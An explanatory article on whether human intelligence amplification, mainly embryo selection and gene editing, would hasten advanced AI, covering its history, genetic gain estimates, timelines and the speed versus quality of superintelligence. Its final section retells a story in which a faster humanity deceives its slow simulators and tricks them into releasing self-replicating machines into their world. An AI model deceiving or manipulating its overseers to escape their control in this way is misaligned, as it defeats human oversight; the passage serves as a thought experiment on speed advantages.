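# Intelligence amplification and human-driven acceleration of AI development

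## The question, its terms and its history

Intelligence amplification is any method of making people better at problems where the limit is thinking, rather than money or stamina. The method could be choosing among embryos by their genes, a brain implant, or a good enough computer. The question is whether having many more people of the highest ability would bring advanced artificial intelligence sooner, and what would happen to everyone else. Some people who study the dangers of AI hope that a cleverer population would make it safe. The worry is that such a population would mostly speed up its development, and that the resulting machines would leave less capable people without work, income or influence.

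### Terms

Discussions of amplification usually measure it in IQ points. IQ is a test score that ranks people relative to one another, scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. A score of 145 is three standard deviations above average, and if scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 reaches it. Because the curve thins out so quickly, raising the average greatly increases the share of people with very high scores. If everybody gained 15 points, the share above today's 145 would rise from about 0.13 per cent to 2.3 per cent, or about seventeen times as many people. A gain of 30 points would raise it to about 16 per cent.

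IQ tests measure performance on short problems with a right answer. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification), also counts judgement, creativity, political charisma, empathy and working well in a team as intelligence. It leaves out kindness, determination and conscientiousness, which it treats as traits of another sort. The essay still uses IQ, on the grounds that abilities that are hard to measure are hard to raise, but it concedes that raising only the measurable part could distort things. A population bred or engineered for test scores might be much better at mathematics but hardly better at running a government.

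In the same essay, strong amplification means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius level. Benson-Tilsen also sets a higher bar in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*: many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which would be an IQ of 205 if the scale went that far. There is nobody to calibrate a test on at that level, because the bell curve puts about one person in a trillion there and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

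*HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes open access, partly because restricting the technology to virtuous people seems unworkable and ethically fraught. But it also expects most people already alive to benefit little, so "everyone else", meaning the people left behind, would include most of the present population whatever the access rules.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all thinking tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the most capable human. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined superintelligence more strictly, as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He counted only behaviour, so his definition does not depend on whether a machine is conscious. "AGI" is used less consistently. *FAQ*, a defence of the genetic route to amplification, reserves "actual" AGI for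 systems able to improve themselves so effectively that they would probably take over the world soon after being built. People can therefore disagree about whether AGI exists even if they agree about what current systems can do.

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research tries to make them do what people intend and to keep them correctable, and its core problem is called alignment. The two overlap in practice, because a system that follows instructions better is more useful in most respects and also safer in one.

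### The worry as six premises

Chalmers recommends stating speculative arguments as premises and a conclusion, so that critics can see exactly what they would have to deny. The worry about amplification consists of six claims.

1. People can raise human ability substantially, and in time to affect the development of AI.
2. Abler people discover more.
3. Ability is what limits AI research, more than computing power, money or the time that experiments take.
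4. Capability research gains more from abler people than safety research does.
5. The resulting AI displaces less capable people, by doing the same jobs better or more cheaply.
6. Nobody is able to prevent this.

The full story needs all six, which makes it less likely than any one of them. Suppose someone gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, granting the ones before it. The whole chain would then hold with a probability of 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. (The 80 is only for illustration.)

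Parts of the chain could still do harm without the rest. If safety research kept pace, AI would do what its owners wanted, but they might well want it to do the work of translators or accountants, who would then be displaced. Ordinary researchers might also build the same AI before amplification had any effect, which would leave less capable people just as badly off.

Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He attaches "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument, and adds that considerations internal to AI can't rule them out. So the last premise, about prevention, is a claim about politics and motives that evidence about intelligence won't settle.

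### Amplifying people with machines

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) starts from a chart of adult IQ scores that shows few people above 150 and nobody above 200. Ashby had no interest in breeding cleverer people. He guessed that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves, which would have been the wrong plan because the real gain in power came from Watt and the steam engine. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his disposal, while his muscles supply about a tenth of one horsepower. Ashby wrote that an amplifier of the same ratio would let a brain-worker bring to his problems "an I.Q of a million". This calculation multiplies an IQ of 100 by 10,000, which treats IQ as a quantity like horsepower even though it is a ranking.

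Ashby's design depended on seeing intelligence as selection. Right answers are easy to produce, but it is hard to reject everything else. The identity cos²x + sin²x = 1, for example, has 13 characters, and if each could be any of 50 symbols, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence of digits more than a hundred thousand times a second. A person can delegate the work of selection. Someone who decides to telephone one of the two plumbers he knows makes a one-bit choice, and his secretary then makes a 15.6-bit choice by picking the number out of a directory of 50,000. A machine in the secretary's place could likewise do more selection than its designer.

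Ashby thought the builders of such a machine could be "quite averagely human". If he was right, AI development never had to wait for geniuses, and the third premise is doubtful. He also had doubts about intelligence tests. One of his aphorisms in the Cybernetics Society's archive reads, "An Intelligence Test measures the degree to which Tester and Subject think alike."

Four years later the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. His evidence was a log of his own working hours in 1957, and he admitted that one subject was a poor sample. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding papers, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements so that he could compare them. Licklider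 was willing to concede the distant future to "machines alone". He expected the creative period of partnership before then to last perhaps 15 years, though he wrote that the figure "may be 10 or 500".

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) treated a trained person together with his tools, language and methods as the unit of study. He accepted Ashby's phrase on the understanding that the whole system would become more intelligent while the person's native intelligence stayed the same. He thought that people's effectiveness was rarely "intelligence limited". His strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next ones, starting with computer programming. Later writers feared a similar feedback loop in machines, but Engelbart's runs through people and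 starts with programming, which is also used to build AI.

### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in an IBM lecture titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, after which people would no longer need to work. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that human scientists "might have to take a back seat" and that cheap robots would cause unemployment. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

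The same essay may contain the earliest version of the question about amplification. Good allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, in which case the hope of rapid progress would lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought the ceiling probably didn't exist, but added that if it did, it might last only until "the artificially-bred human geniuses attack the problem!" Amplified people would then get past the ceiling, and machines would continue the progress from there. Good made this suggestion in a single sentence and gave no argument for it.

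Good's best-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it would design better machines, which would design better ones again. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that condition, which states the safety problem. Good still wanted the machine built early because he believed human survival depended on it.

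Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two traditions in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and named amplification as one way of getting there. He called it "a much easier road" than pure AI because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. By amplification he mostly meant networks and interfaces. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

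Vinge had hoped to show that intelligence amplification was also the safer route, but he ended up unsure. One of his readers pointed out that amplifying individuals makes "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge conceded that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with an evolutionary history of deadly competition. He also saw automation leaving the productive work to an ever smaller fraction of humanity. He thought laws against automation would fail, because its economic and military advantage was so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. These are early forms of the claims about displacement and prevention, which Vinge asserted more than he argued for.

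### AI first or amplification first

In the early 2010s, whether intelligence amplification or advanced AI would arrive first became a practical dispute among people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Participants included Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. Amplification might produce people smart enough to make AI safe, or it might spread through the whole economy and speed up everything, including the development of unsafe AI.

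The dispute came back in 2025, largely through Benson-Tilsen, the researcher in the title of Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project after seven years at MIRI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, writing as tsvibt (2025), he said he had always taken the value of more human brainpower for granted, until several people asked whether more smart people would just mean more people building AGI. He defends amplification on balance, but some of the reasons against it give him "real pause". Much of the argument since then has been about timing. *New cause area* argues that strong amplification is worth having even if it takes 40 years, as long as the alternative is 50 years. A reader objected that a child born today won't be doing research for another 20 to 25 years.

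As of December 2026, the strongest public models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI research system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, as The Quantum Insider (November 2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The same month, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work.

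## How far human intelligence could be raised, and how soon

The first premise of the worry is that people can raise human ability substantially, and soon enough to affect the development of AI. As of December 2026, companies sell one biological method, embryo selection. It probably adds 5 to 7 IQ points when a couple has ten embryos, and many couples have fewer. Other methods could in theory add 30 points or more, but each depends on a step that nobody has yet managed in humans.

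### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each one and compute a polygenic score, which is a sum over thousands or millions of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with test results in large samples of people. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score to transfer to the womb. The procedure doesn't alter any DNA, so the couple could have had the same child without it.

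The possible gain depends on how much a couple's embryos differ. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) uses a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. That number can be derived from the variance of IQ, which is 15 squared, or 225. If genes with simple additive effects account for half of it, they contribute 112.5. Half of that lies between families and half between siblings, so the variance between siblings is about 56, and its square root is 7.5. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect predictor would therefore gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, which is also what Shulman and Bostrom found when they simulated ten million couples.

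Real scores capture only some of the genetic differences. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in ability across the population, counting only the direct effects of a person's own genes, the average gain from ten embryos is

gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(R² / 2)

where the 2 is there because siblings differ by only half of the genetic variance. A score that explains 10 per cent gives about 5 points. The table shows the average gain, in IQ points, over an embryo picked at random.

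| Embryos | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Increasing the number of embryos from ten to twenty adds less than two points with either realistic score, while doubling the share of variance explained adds about two.

The relevant R² for choosing among a couple's embryos is the one that measures how well a score predicts differences between siblings. Children of educated parents inherit their parents' genes and also grow up around their parents' books, and a score built by comparing strangers picks up both effects. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so the predictive power that comes from differences between homes wouldn't help the couple choose among them.

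The best published estimate comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a paper from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. The paper tested a genetic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Among unrelated people, the score explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in results on a short reasoning test. Comparing siblings reduces that to about 12.6 per cent, which would mean a gain of 5.8 IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos. But the reasoning test has only 13 questions, and the results of people who take it twice correlate at about 0.61. The paper therefore corrects for this measurement error, pools the result with a smaller American sample, and gets a correlation of 0.45 between the score and underlying ability. That is about 20 per cent of the variance, or a gain of 7.3 points from ten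 embryos.

A rival company, Nucleus Genomics, published very similar numbers in September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus's model explains about 19 per cent of the variation within families, and the best of ten embryos should beat the average one by about 7.2 points. Nucleus also gives an expected gap of 14.3 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos, but a couple would gain that much only if they would otherwise have chosen the lowest-scoring one.

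The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more pessimistic in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Using a large sibling study's estimate that common genetic variants explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ through direct effects, he calculated that selecting among ten embryos could gain at most about 6 points. Herasight's figure before correcting for noisy tests, 12.6 per cent, is just under that 14 per cent limit, so most of the apparent disagreement is about whether to make the correction. The correction seems right in principle, since parents would be selecting for ability rather than for luck on a single test. It depends heavily on one estimate of how noisy the test is, although a separate method in the same paper gives almost the same answer.

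The disagreement about the sibling comparison is harder to resolve. In the Herasight data, nearly 90 per cent of the score's effect remains when siblings are compared. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) describes a study of British twins from age 7 to 26 in which about half of the prediction for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families, which embryo selection can't use. The best scores in Lin's account explain up to 18 per cent of differences between people. Half of that would be 9 per cent, or about 5 points. The scores are built from different data, and Herasight left out years of schooling because it predicts poorly within families. Outsiders can't fully check this because the company keeps its method secret, and one of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejection for that reason.

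Better prediction won't add much more. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis on the website of the writer Gwern, estimated that selecting from ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points with the best genetic score of 2016, and at most about 9 with a score based on common variants. The gain has roughly doubled in ten years and is already most of the way to that limit. If whole-genome sequencing let a score explain 40 per cent of the variance in intelligence, which is near the top of recent estimates, the gain would be about 10 points.

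In practice, couples can expect smaller gains than these averages. Gusev regards ten healthy embryos as optimistic, and the highest-scoring one may fail to implant. The scores are also less accurate outside the European populations that supplied most of the data. In the Herasight paper, the score kept 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans and 59 per cent in East Asian Americans. Individual results would vary widely around the 7-point average. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child chosen as the best of ten would outscore a randomly chosen sibling roughly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. All of these figures come from models and from data on adults or children who were not selected as embryos. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* dates the first announced birth after polygenic selection to 2021, so there is no selected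 adult to test.

Side effects are another unknown, because the same gene can influence several traits. Herasight looked for harmful associations with 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly helpful ones, including fewer symptoms of attention disorder and no significant rise in autistic traits. This is reassuring about a shift of 7 points but provides little evidence about a shift of 50.

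### The market and the law

Customers in the United States can now buy embryo scoring. *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* cites prices of up to $50,000 and says one motive is the belief that people will need more intelligence to manage AI safely. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) describes a Nucleus service that covers about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offers predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence.

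Professional bodies have objected, and *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes a divide among scientists. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) advises clinics against polygenic screening even for disease. Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) places selection for intelligence outside reproductive medicine and adds that many IVF cycles yield too few embryos for a ranking to matter. No federal law backs this guidance. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that the company change or drop some of its claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal, as Radar Digital reported. Britain and India prohibit selecting embryos for certain characteristics,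 which limits what Nucleus can sell there, according to *Nucleus Genomics*, an encyclopaedia entry on the company.

### What a few points do at the top

Gusev notes that 7 points is less than the 8 points by which one person's score typically changes between two tests a month apart. But if a whole population gained 7 points, the share above 145 would rise about fourfold and the share above 160 about six and a half times. A 15-point gain would multiply the share above 145 by seventeen and the share above 160 by about 43, from one person in 32,000 to one in 740.

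These multipliers apply only to people who receive the gain. If one birth in a hundred involved selection worth 7 IQ points, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by only about 3 per cent. Couples who pay for selection may well be more able than average, which would make the effect larger, but it would still be small compared with what a country gains from, say, educating more of the bright children it already has.

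The arithmetic also assumes that ability follows a bell curve even at the extremes. Test publishers scale scores to fit the curve, but a sample of 2,000 contains only about three people above 145, so they have little data for scaling the highest scores. The multiplier of 43 is the share of people above 145 divided by the share above 160, because a 15-point gain would move everyone above 145 to above 160. If the real number of people above 160 is ten times what the curve predicts, the multiplier drops to about 4. A 15-point gain would probably still increase the number of people above 160, but the multiplier is too uncertain to plan around.

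Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. That still looks right twelve years later. They thought very large changes would also require growing eggs and sperm from stem cells.

### Selecting over and over

Breeders have changed cattle and maize greatly by selecting in every generation. In people that would take centuries, because each generation takes 20 or 30 years to grow up. In 2009 Shulman described a way to avoid this wait, which he called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryo from a batch, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, combine those with eggs or sperm from another selected embryo, and pick again from the new batch. Only the last embryo would become a child. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the possible gain at several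 standard deviations. MIRI said in *New Paper*, its announcement of Shulman and Bostrom's article, that the technique mattered strategically for what it then called Friendly AI.

With the 20 per cent score, each round would add about 7 points, so five rounds would add about 36, enough for strong amplification. This assumes that the score keeps its accuracy and that the embryos in each cross are unrelated. Because the embryos must be unrelated, the number of genetic parents doubles each round, from two in the first to 32 in the fifth. Each of the 32 would contribute about 3 per cent of the child's DNA, roughly as much as a great-great-great-grandparent does, and it isn't clear how many couples would want a child so distantly related to them.

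Benson-Tilsen also relies on selecting whole chromosomes. A person carries two copies of each chromosome and passes on one that mixes the two. If a laboratory could choose the better copy every time, for both parents, the gain would be about 25 points in one generation from two parents, according to an additive calculation using today's score. Nobody can do this in humans, but the calculation shows that the main obstacle to a large gain is now handling cells rather than prediction.

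Researchers have made progress towards growing eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, and the resulting pups lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own. Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had used a human blood sample to grow miniature ovaries containing early egg cells. These cells have not matured, so they cannot be fertilised. Work on human sperm is at a similar stage. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes work at the University of Pennsylvania in which human cells, transplanted into live mice along with supporting tissue from mouse testes, became early sperm cells. Some began the division that halves the number of chromosomes, but none completed development. In *Male infertility and the premature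 commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, Delange (2026) discusses claims that others have grown human sperm outside the body.

Ten years after researchers grew mouse eggs in the lab, human cells have reached the first stage of that process. Mature human eggs might follow in a few years, or the last steps might prove difficult. Regulators would then want evidence that the children are healthy, which takes years to collect even for one generation of lab-grown eggs. Repeated selection requires several such generations in a row, and any errors that the culture introduces would build up from round to round.

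The scores might also fail under selection this strong. They assume that the variants' effects add up linearly, which works for people within the ordinary range. *An Open-Source Repo for Embryo Selection, Validated on OpenSNP*, a post that offers free scoring tools, acknowledges that this linearity will break down at some point, perhaps ten standard deviations out. Gusev points to an analysis of UK Biobank in which the variants' direct effects on a person's own IQ correlated at −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. He doesn't believe that the genes truly work in opposite directions, and thinks it more likely that researchers have missed some source of bias. If so, each of the five rounds of selection would also select on that bias.

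### Editing genes

An alternative is to change an embryo's DNA directly. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui did so in 2018, when he tried to disable one gene in twin girls to protect them from HIV. He didn't produce the exact change he intended, and the cells of at least one twin carried different versions of the edit. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

A large gain in intelligence would take many edits. In a simulation in the Herasight paper, 10,000 locations in the genome account for 35 per cent of the variance. If all of those had equal effects and both versions of each variant were common, changing one DNA letter would add about an eighth of an IQ point, so a gain of 30 points would take about 240 edits. Real effects are unequal, so fewer edits could be enough if those with the largest effects were made first. But if each edit carried even a 1 per cent risk of serious damage, an embryo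 would have about a 9 per cent chance of coming through 240 edits unharmed.

Editing also requires more precise knowledge of the genome than selection does. A polygenic score can include variants that have no effect themselves, as long as they sit near ones that do, because children inherit DNA in long stretches. An editor has to change the variant that causes the effect, and for most of the genome nobody knows which one it is.

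Embryo editing also faces a legal barrier in the United States, where Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos. Some investors are interested anyway, and in 2025 a company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing to prevent disease. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes embryo editing as part of a market where some families already buy a possible genetic advantage that others can't.

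Editing an adult's brain would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor made for his own rare mutation, which shows how quickly gene editing is advancing. But that treatment targeted a single DNA letter in the liver, which readily absorbs the fatty particles that carry the editor. The brain has a barrier that keeps such particles out, and hundreds of edits would have to reach a large share of its roughly 86 billion neurons. Many of the variants probably act while the brain is forming, so a 30-year-old might get only part of the benefit, or none, even if every edit succeeded.

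### Implants

A brain-computer interface records activity from neurons through electrodes, and software translates it into commands. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Its first recipient, a paralysed man, began moving a cursor with it in early 2024, and the company had reported twelve recipients by September 2025. At the University of California, Davis, researchers implanted 256 electrodes in a man with motor neurone disease, and the system speaks for him in a synthetic version of his own voice, with about 97 per cent of the words correct. These implants restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and none has made a healthy person better at solving problems.

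A brain implant that only sends signals out to a computer seems unlikely to raise intelligence. A healthy mathematician can already type faster than she can think of theorems, and a direct link to a computer would give her little beyond what the software already offers through a screen. To amplify intelligence, an implant would have to improve the thinking itself, perhaps by connecting distant brain areas or supplying extra memory, and nobody knows what signals it should send. Benson-Tilsen guesses that this might require several tenfold increases in the number of electrodes, each of which could take several years of research.

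Benson-Tilsen thinks adult methods in general would take decades. Researchers can already learn which genes go with intelligence from billions of living people, whereas an experiment on one volunteer's brain yields a single data point after a year. Animals are useful only for testing safety, because there is no good way to measure in a monkey the intelligence one hopes to raise in a human. He works on the genetic route and could be expected to favor it, but he says he would probably leave it to join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The case against adult methods seems strong at present but weaker as a forecast, because the main obstacle is that no one knows how to do it, and a discovery could change that suddenly.

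### Waiting for the children to grow up

An embryo chosen this month could become a child in 2027 and a working researcher between about 2047 and 2052. Repeated selection would start later, because it will take years to produce mature eggs and sperm in the laboratory and show that they are safe. Even the 2060s seem early for those children to be working as researchers. AI may speed up the laboratory work, but it can't do much to shorten the time children take to grow up.

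Benson-Tilsen concedes that the genetic route is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. His first reply is that people are too confident it will come that soon. He sees no convincing case that researchers have found the core ideas behind general intelligence. He argues that current systems got most of their skill from absorbing human work and are still worse than people at learning from few examples and inventing good new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up AI research less than many hope, because the most important research isn't held up by coding.

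His second reply is a calculation. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is then 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. Work that made humanity safe in year 40 instead of year 50 would remove that much risk. With a 10 per cent chance each year, the reduction is about 1 per cent, which he still considers well worth having. The calculation treats every arrival before humanity is made safe as a disaster and every later one as harmless. It also assumes that more intelligent people would make humanity safe, though they might instead hasten AGI.

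Under the same assumptions, whether a child selected today starts research before AGI arrives depends heavily on the yearly chance of AGI. If that chance is 5 per cent, the child has a 28 per cent chance of starting research at 25 in a world still without AGI. At 10 per cent a year, this falls to 7 per cent, and at 20 per cent a year, to less than half of one per cent.

Developments up to December 2026 have made Benson-Tilsen's first reply harder to defend. If AI systems mostly replay what people have shown them, they should do poorly on problems people haven't solved. The AI-found proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture counts against this view, because there was no human proof to absorb. Mathematics may be a special case, because a system can practise on it endlessly and a computer can check the answers. Benson-Tilsen's description still fits fairly well where nothing checks the answers.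 When Epoch AI gave recent models its own staff's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. But these models can often finish a day's software work unaided, and betting that their weaknesses will last until 2050 would take a good deal of confidence.

A fixed yearly chance of AGI is too simple, however, and a more realistic model strengthens his case. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that current methods lead to AGI, with a 20 per cent chance of it arriving each year, and a 50 per cent chance that they stall, which cuts the yearly chance to 2 per cent. Someone with these beliefs thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive soon. Yet a child selected today would have a 30 per cent chance of starting research before AGI, and solving safety in year 40 instead of year 50 would raise the chance of solving it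 before AGI by about 4 percentage points. Nearly all of both figures comes from the possibility of a stall. The value of amplification therefore depends much more on how likely current methods are to stall than on the year in which AGI will probably arrive.

A long, agreed halt to AI development would have the same effect as an unplanned stall. Benson-Tilsen wants a halt, but argues that it would be wasted unless people used the time to prepare something that works afterwards. He reckons that bringing amplification forward by a year is as useful as extending the halt by a year. A ten-year halt would end while a child selected today was still at primary school, although it might be long enough to find out whether human eggs can mature in a dish. After 30 years, the first selected children would be researchers in their late twenties, and a second group, produced by repeated selection, might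 be at school. The researchers could work on safety, but they could also work for anyone who wanted to resume AI development.

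## Intelligence, speed and numbers as separate assumptions

If embryo selection or editing works as its supporters hope, the children will grow up to think better than today's researchers. But their brains won't run any faster, and choosing one embryo instead of another doesn't increase the population. Writers who discuss very capable populations often change ability, speed and numbers together, which makes it easy to credit intelligence with results that come from speed or numbers.

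### Better, faster and more

Chalmers assumes that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent, so a system that only runs faster hasn't become more intelligent. He also separates Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, from a speed explosion, in which faster computers design faster computers. Either could happen without the other. In a footnote he adds a "population explosion", a rapid increase in the number of artificial researchers, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff discussed in 1985.

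One of his examples combines speed and intelligence. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. The first step takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. In theory, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, although physics would stop the process at some point. The explosive growth comes from the gain in speed, because without it four years would be enough for only two steps, and the machine would end up 21 per cent more intelligent.

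The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define the third form, quality superintelligence, as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares the gap between such a system and people to the gap between people and other animals. Hutter (2012) also uses animals to separate ability from speed in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, noting that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster.

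*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one. He says a dropped teacup would seem to this brain to fall for hours, though a one-metre fall would seem to last about 75 minutes. The brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, but speed alone would not make the thesis better than the one the same person would have written in four or five years.

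Ten people also differ from one person thinking ten times faster. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. A group has to divide the work into parts that its members can do at the same time, and spend time sharing what they find. It may have an advantage if its members know different things or approach problems differently.

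Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could produce the others in the long run. The worry about amplification depends on a similar idea, that people enhanced only in intelligence might build machines that are also fast and numerous.

### Speed needs something slower to compare with

Hutter, a computer scientist, imagines a society of people simulated on a computer. If a faster computer sped up everything in their world equally, they couldn't tell, because their clocks, experiments and colleagues would speed up along with their thoughts. They would notice only if they could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down.

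Outsiders would see the opposite. For a while they could record the simulated society and play it back in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually, Hutter argues, they might see nothing but noise. An advanced society has good reason to compress its information, and compression works by removing patterns. Once every pattern is gone, the data look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the code. The argument is reasonable for extreme speeds, but it gives little reason to expect noise from a society running ten or a hundred times faster than ours, which might still write in English. Sandberg (2018) warns of a separate danger, that people can lose control simply because they can't keep track of fast change.

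By contrast, people would notice a uniform gain in ability without any outside comparison. If everyone became more intelligent by the same amount, test publishers would rescale IQ so that the average was 100 again, and nobody's rank would change. But people might solve problems that their parents could not.

Hutter also considers speeding up only the thinker or only the surroundings. A faster thinker has more time to reflect on each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought. A thinker with faster surroundings, such as colleagues who answer at once, has more information for each decision but less time to think it over. Both speed-ups can improve decisions, though probably only up to a limit. Adding simulated people does not make any individual faster or cleverer. The larger society may produce more inventions per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people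 involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

Ability might have a ceiling too. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and two perfect players can differ only in how fast they move. Hutter doubts that people are anywhere near such a ceiling in the real world, though he can't rule it out.

### A world with an average IQ of 140

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) starts with the kind of population that amplification might produce. Gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140, and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. (A bell curve moved up by 40 points, with the same spread, would make them about one in 54, so the story is cautious here.)

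Then the stars start to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. After six or seven weeks the flickering stops, leaving 4,194,304 binary digits that form a grid. Physicists argue for ten years about what the grid shows. A second grid arrives and supports the theory that the first is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. More grids follow, one every ten years, and they turn out to be frames of a video. The senders, who are trying to teach humanity the word for "rock", live in a different universe, probably the one containing the computer that simulates Earth.

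The senders are dim, and their time passes very slowly compared with Earth's. Humanity pretends to be stupid, persuades them to provide internet access, learns their physics and tricks one of them into mixing the contents of vials that arrive by post. The mixture produces tiny machines that can act in the senders' world. This takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion human years, from when they began speaking to humanity.

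That is a ratio of about 60 billion to one, and the plot depends mostly on it. The humans need about a century to solve the other universe's version of protein folding, which is about a twentieth of a second for the senders. If the two sides thought at the same speed, the senders would have had a hundred years to notice what was happening.

The extra 40 IQ points matter less. Yudkowsky writes that our own civilisation would also find the right kind of theory if it had ten years to study each frame, and that a world with an average IQ of 140 certainly would. Ability probably matters more once the humans begin to deceive the senders, whose Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates. Even then, the humans spend about 3.5 million years on Earth, or half an hour of the senders' time, studying the senders' psychology and talking them into giving internet access. A team of ordinary ability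 could rehearse quite thoroughly in that time.

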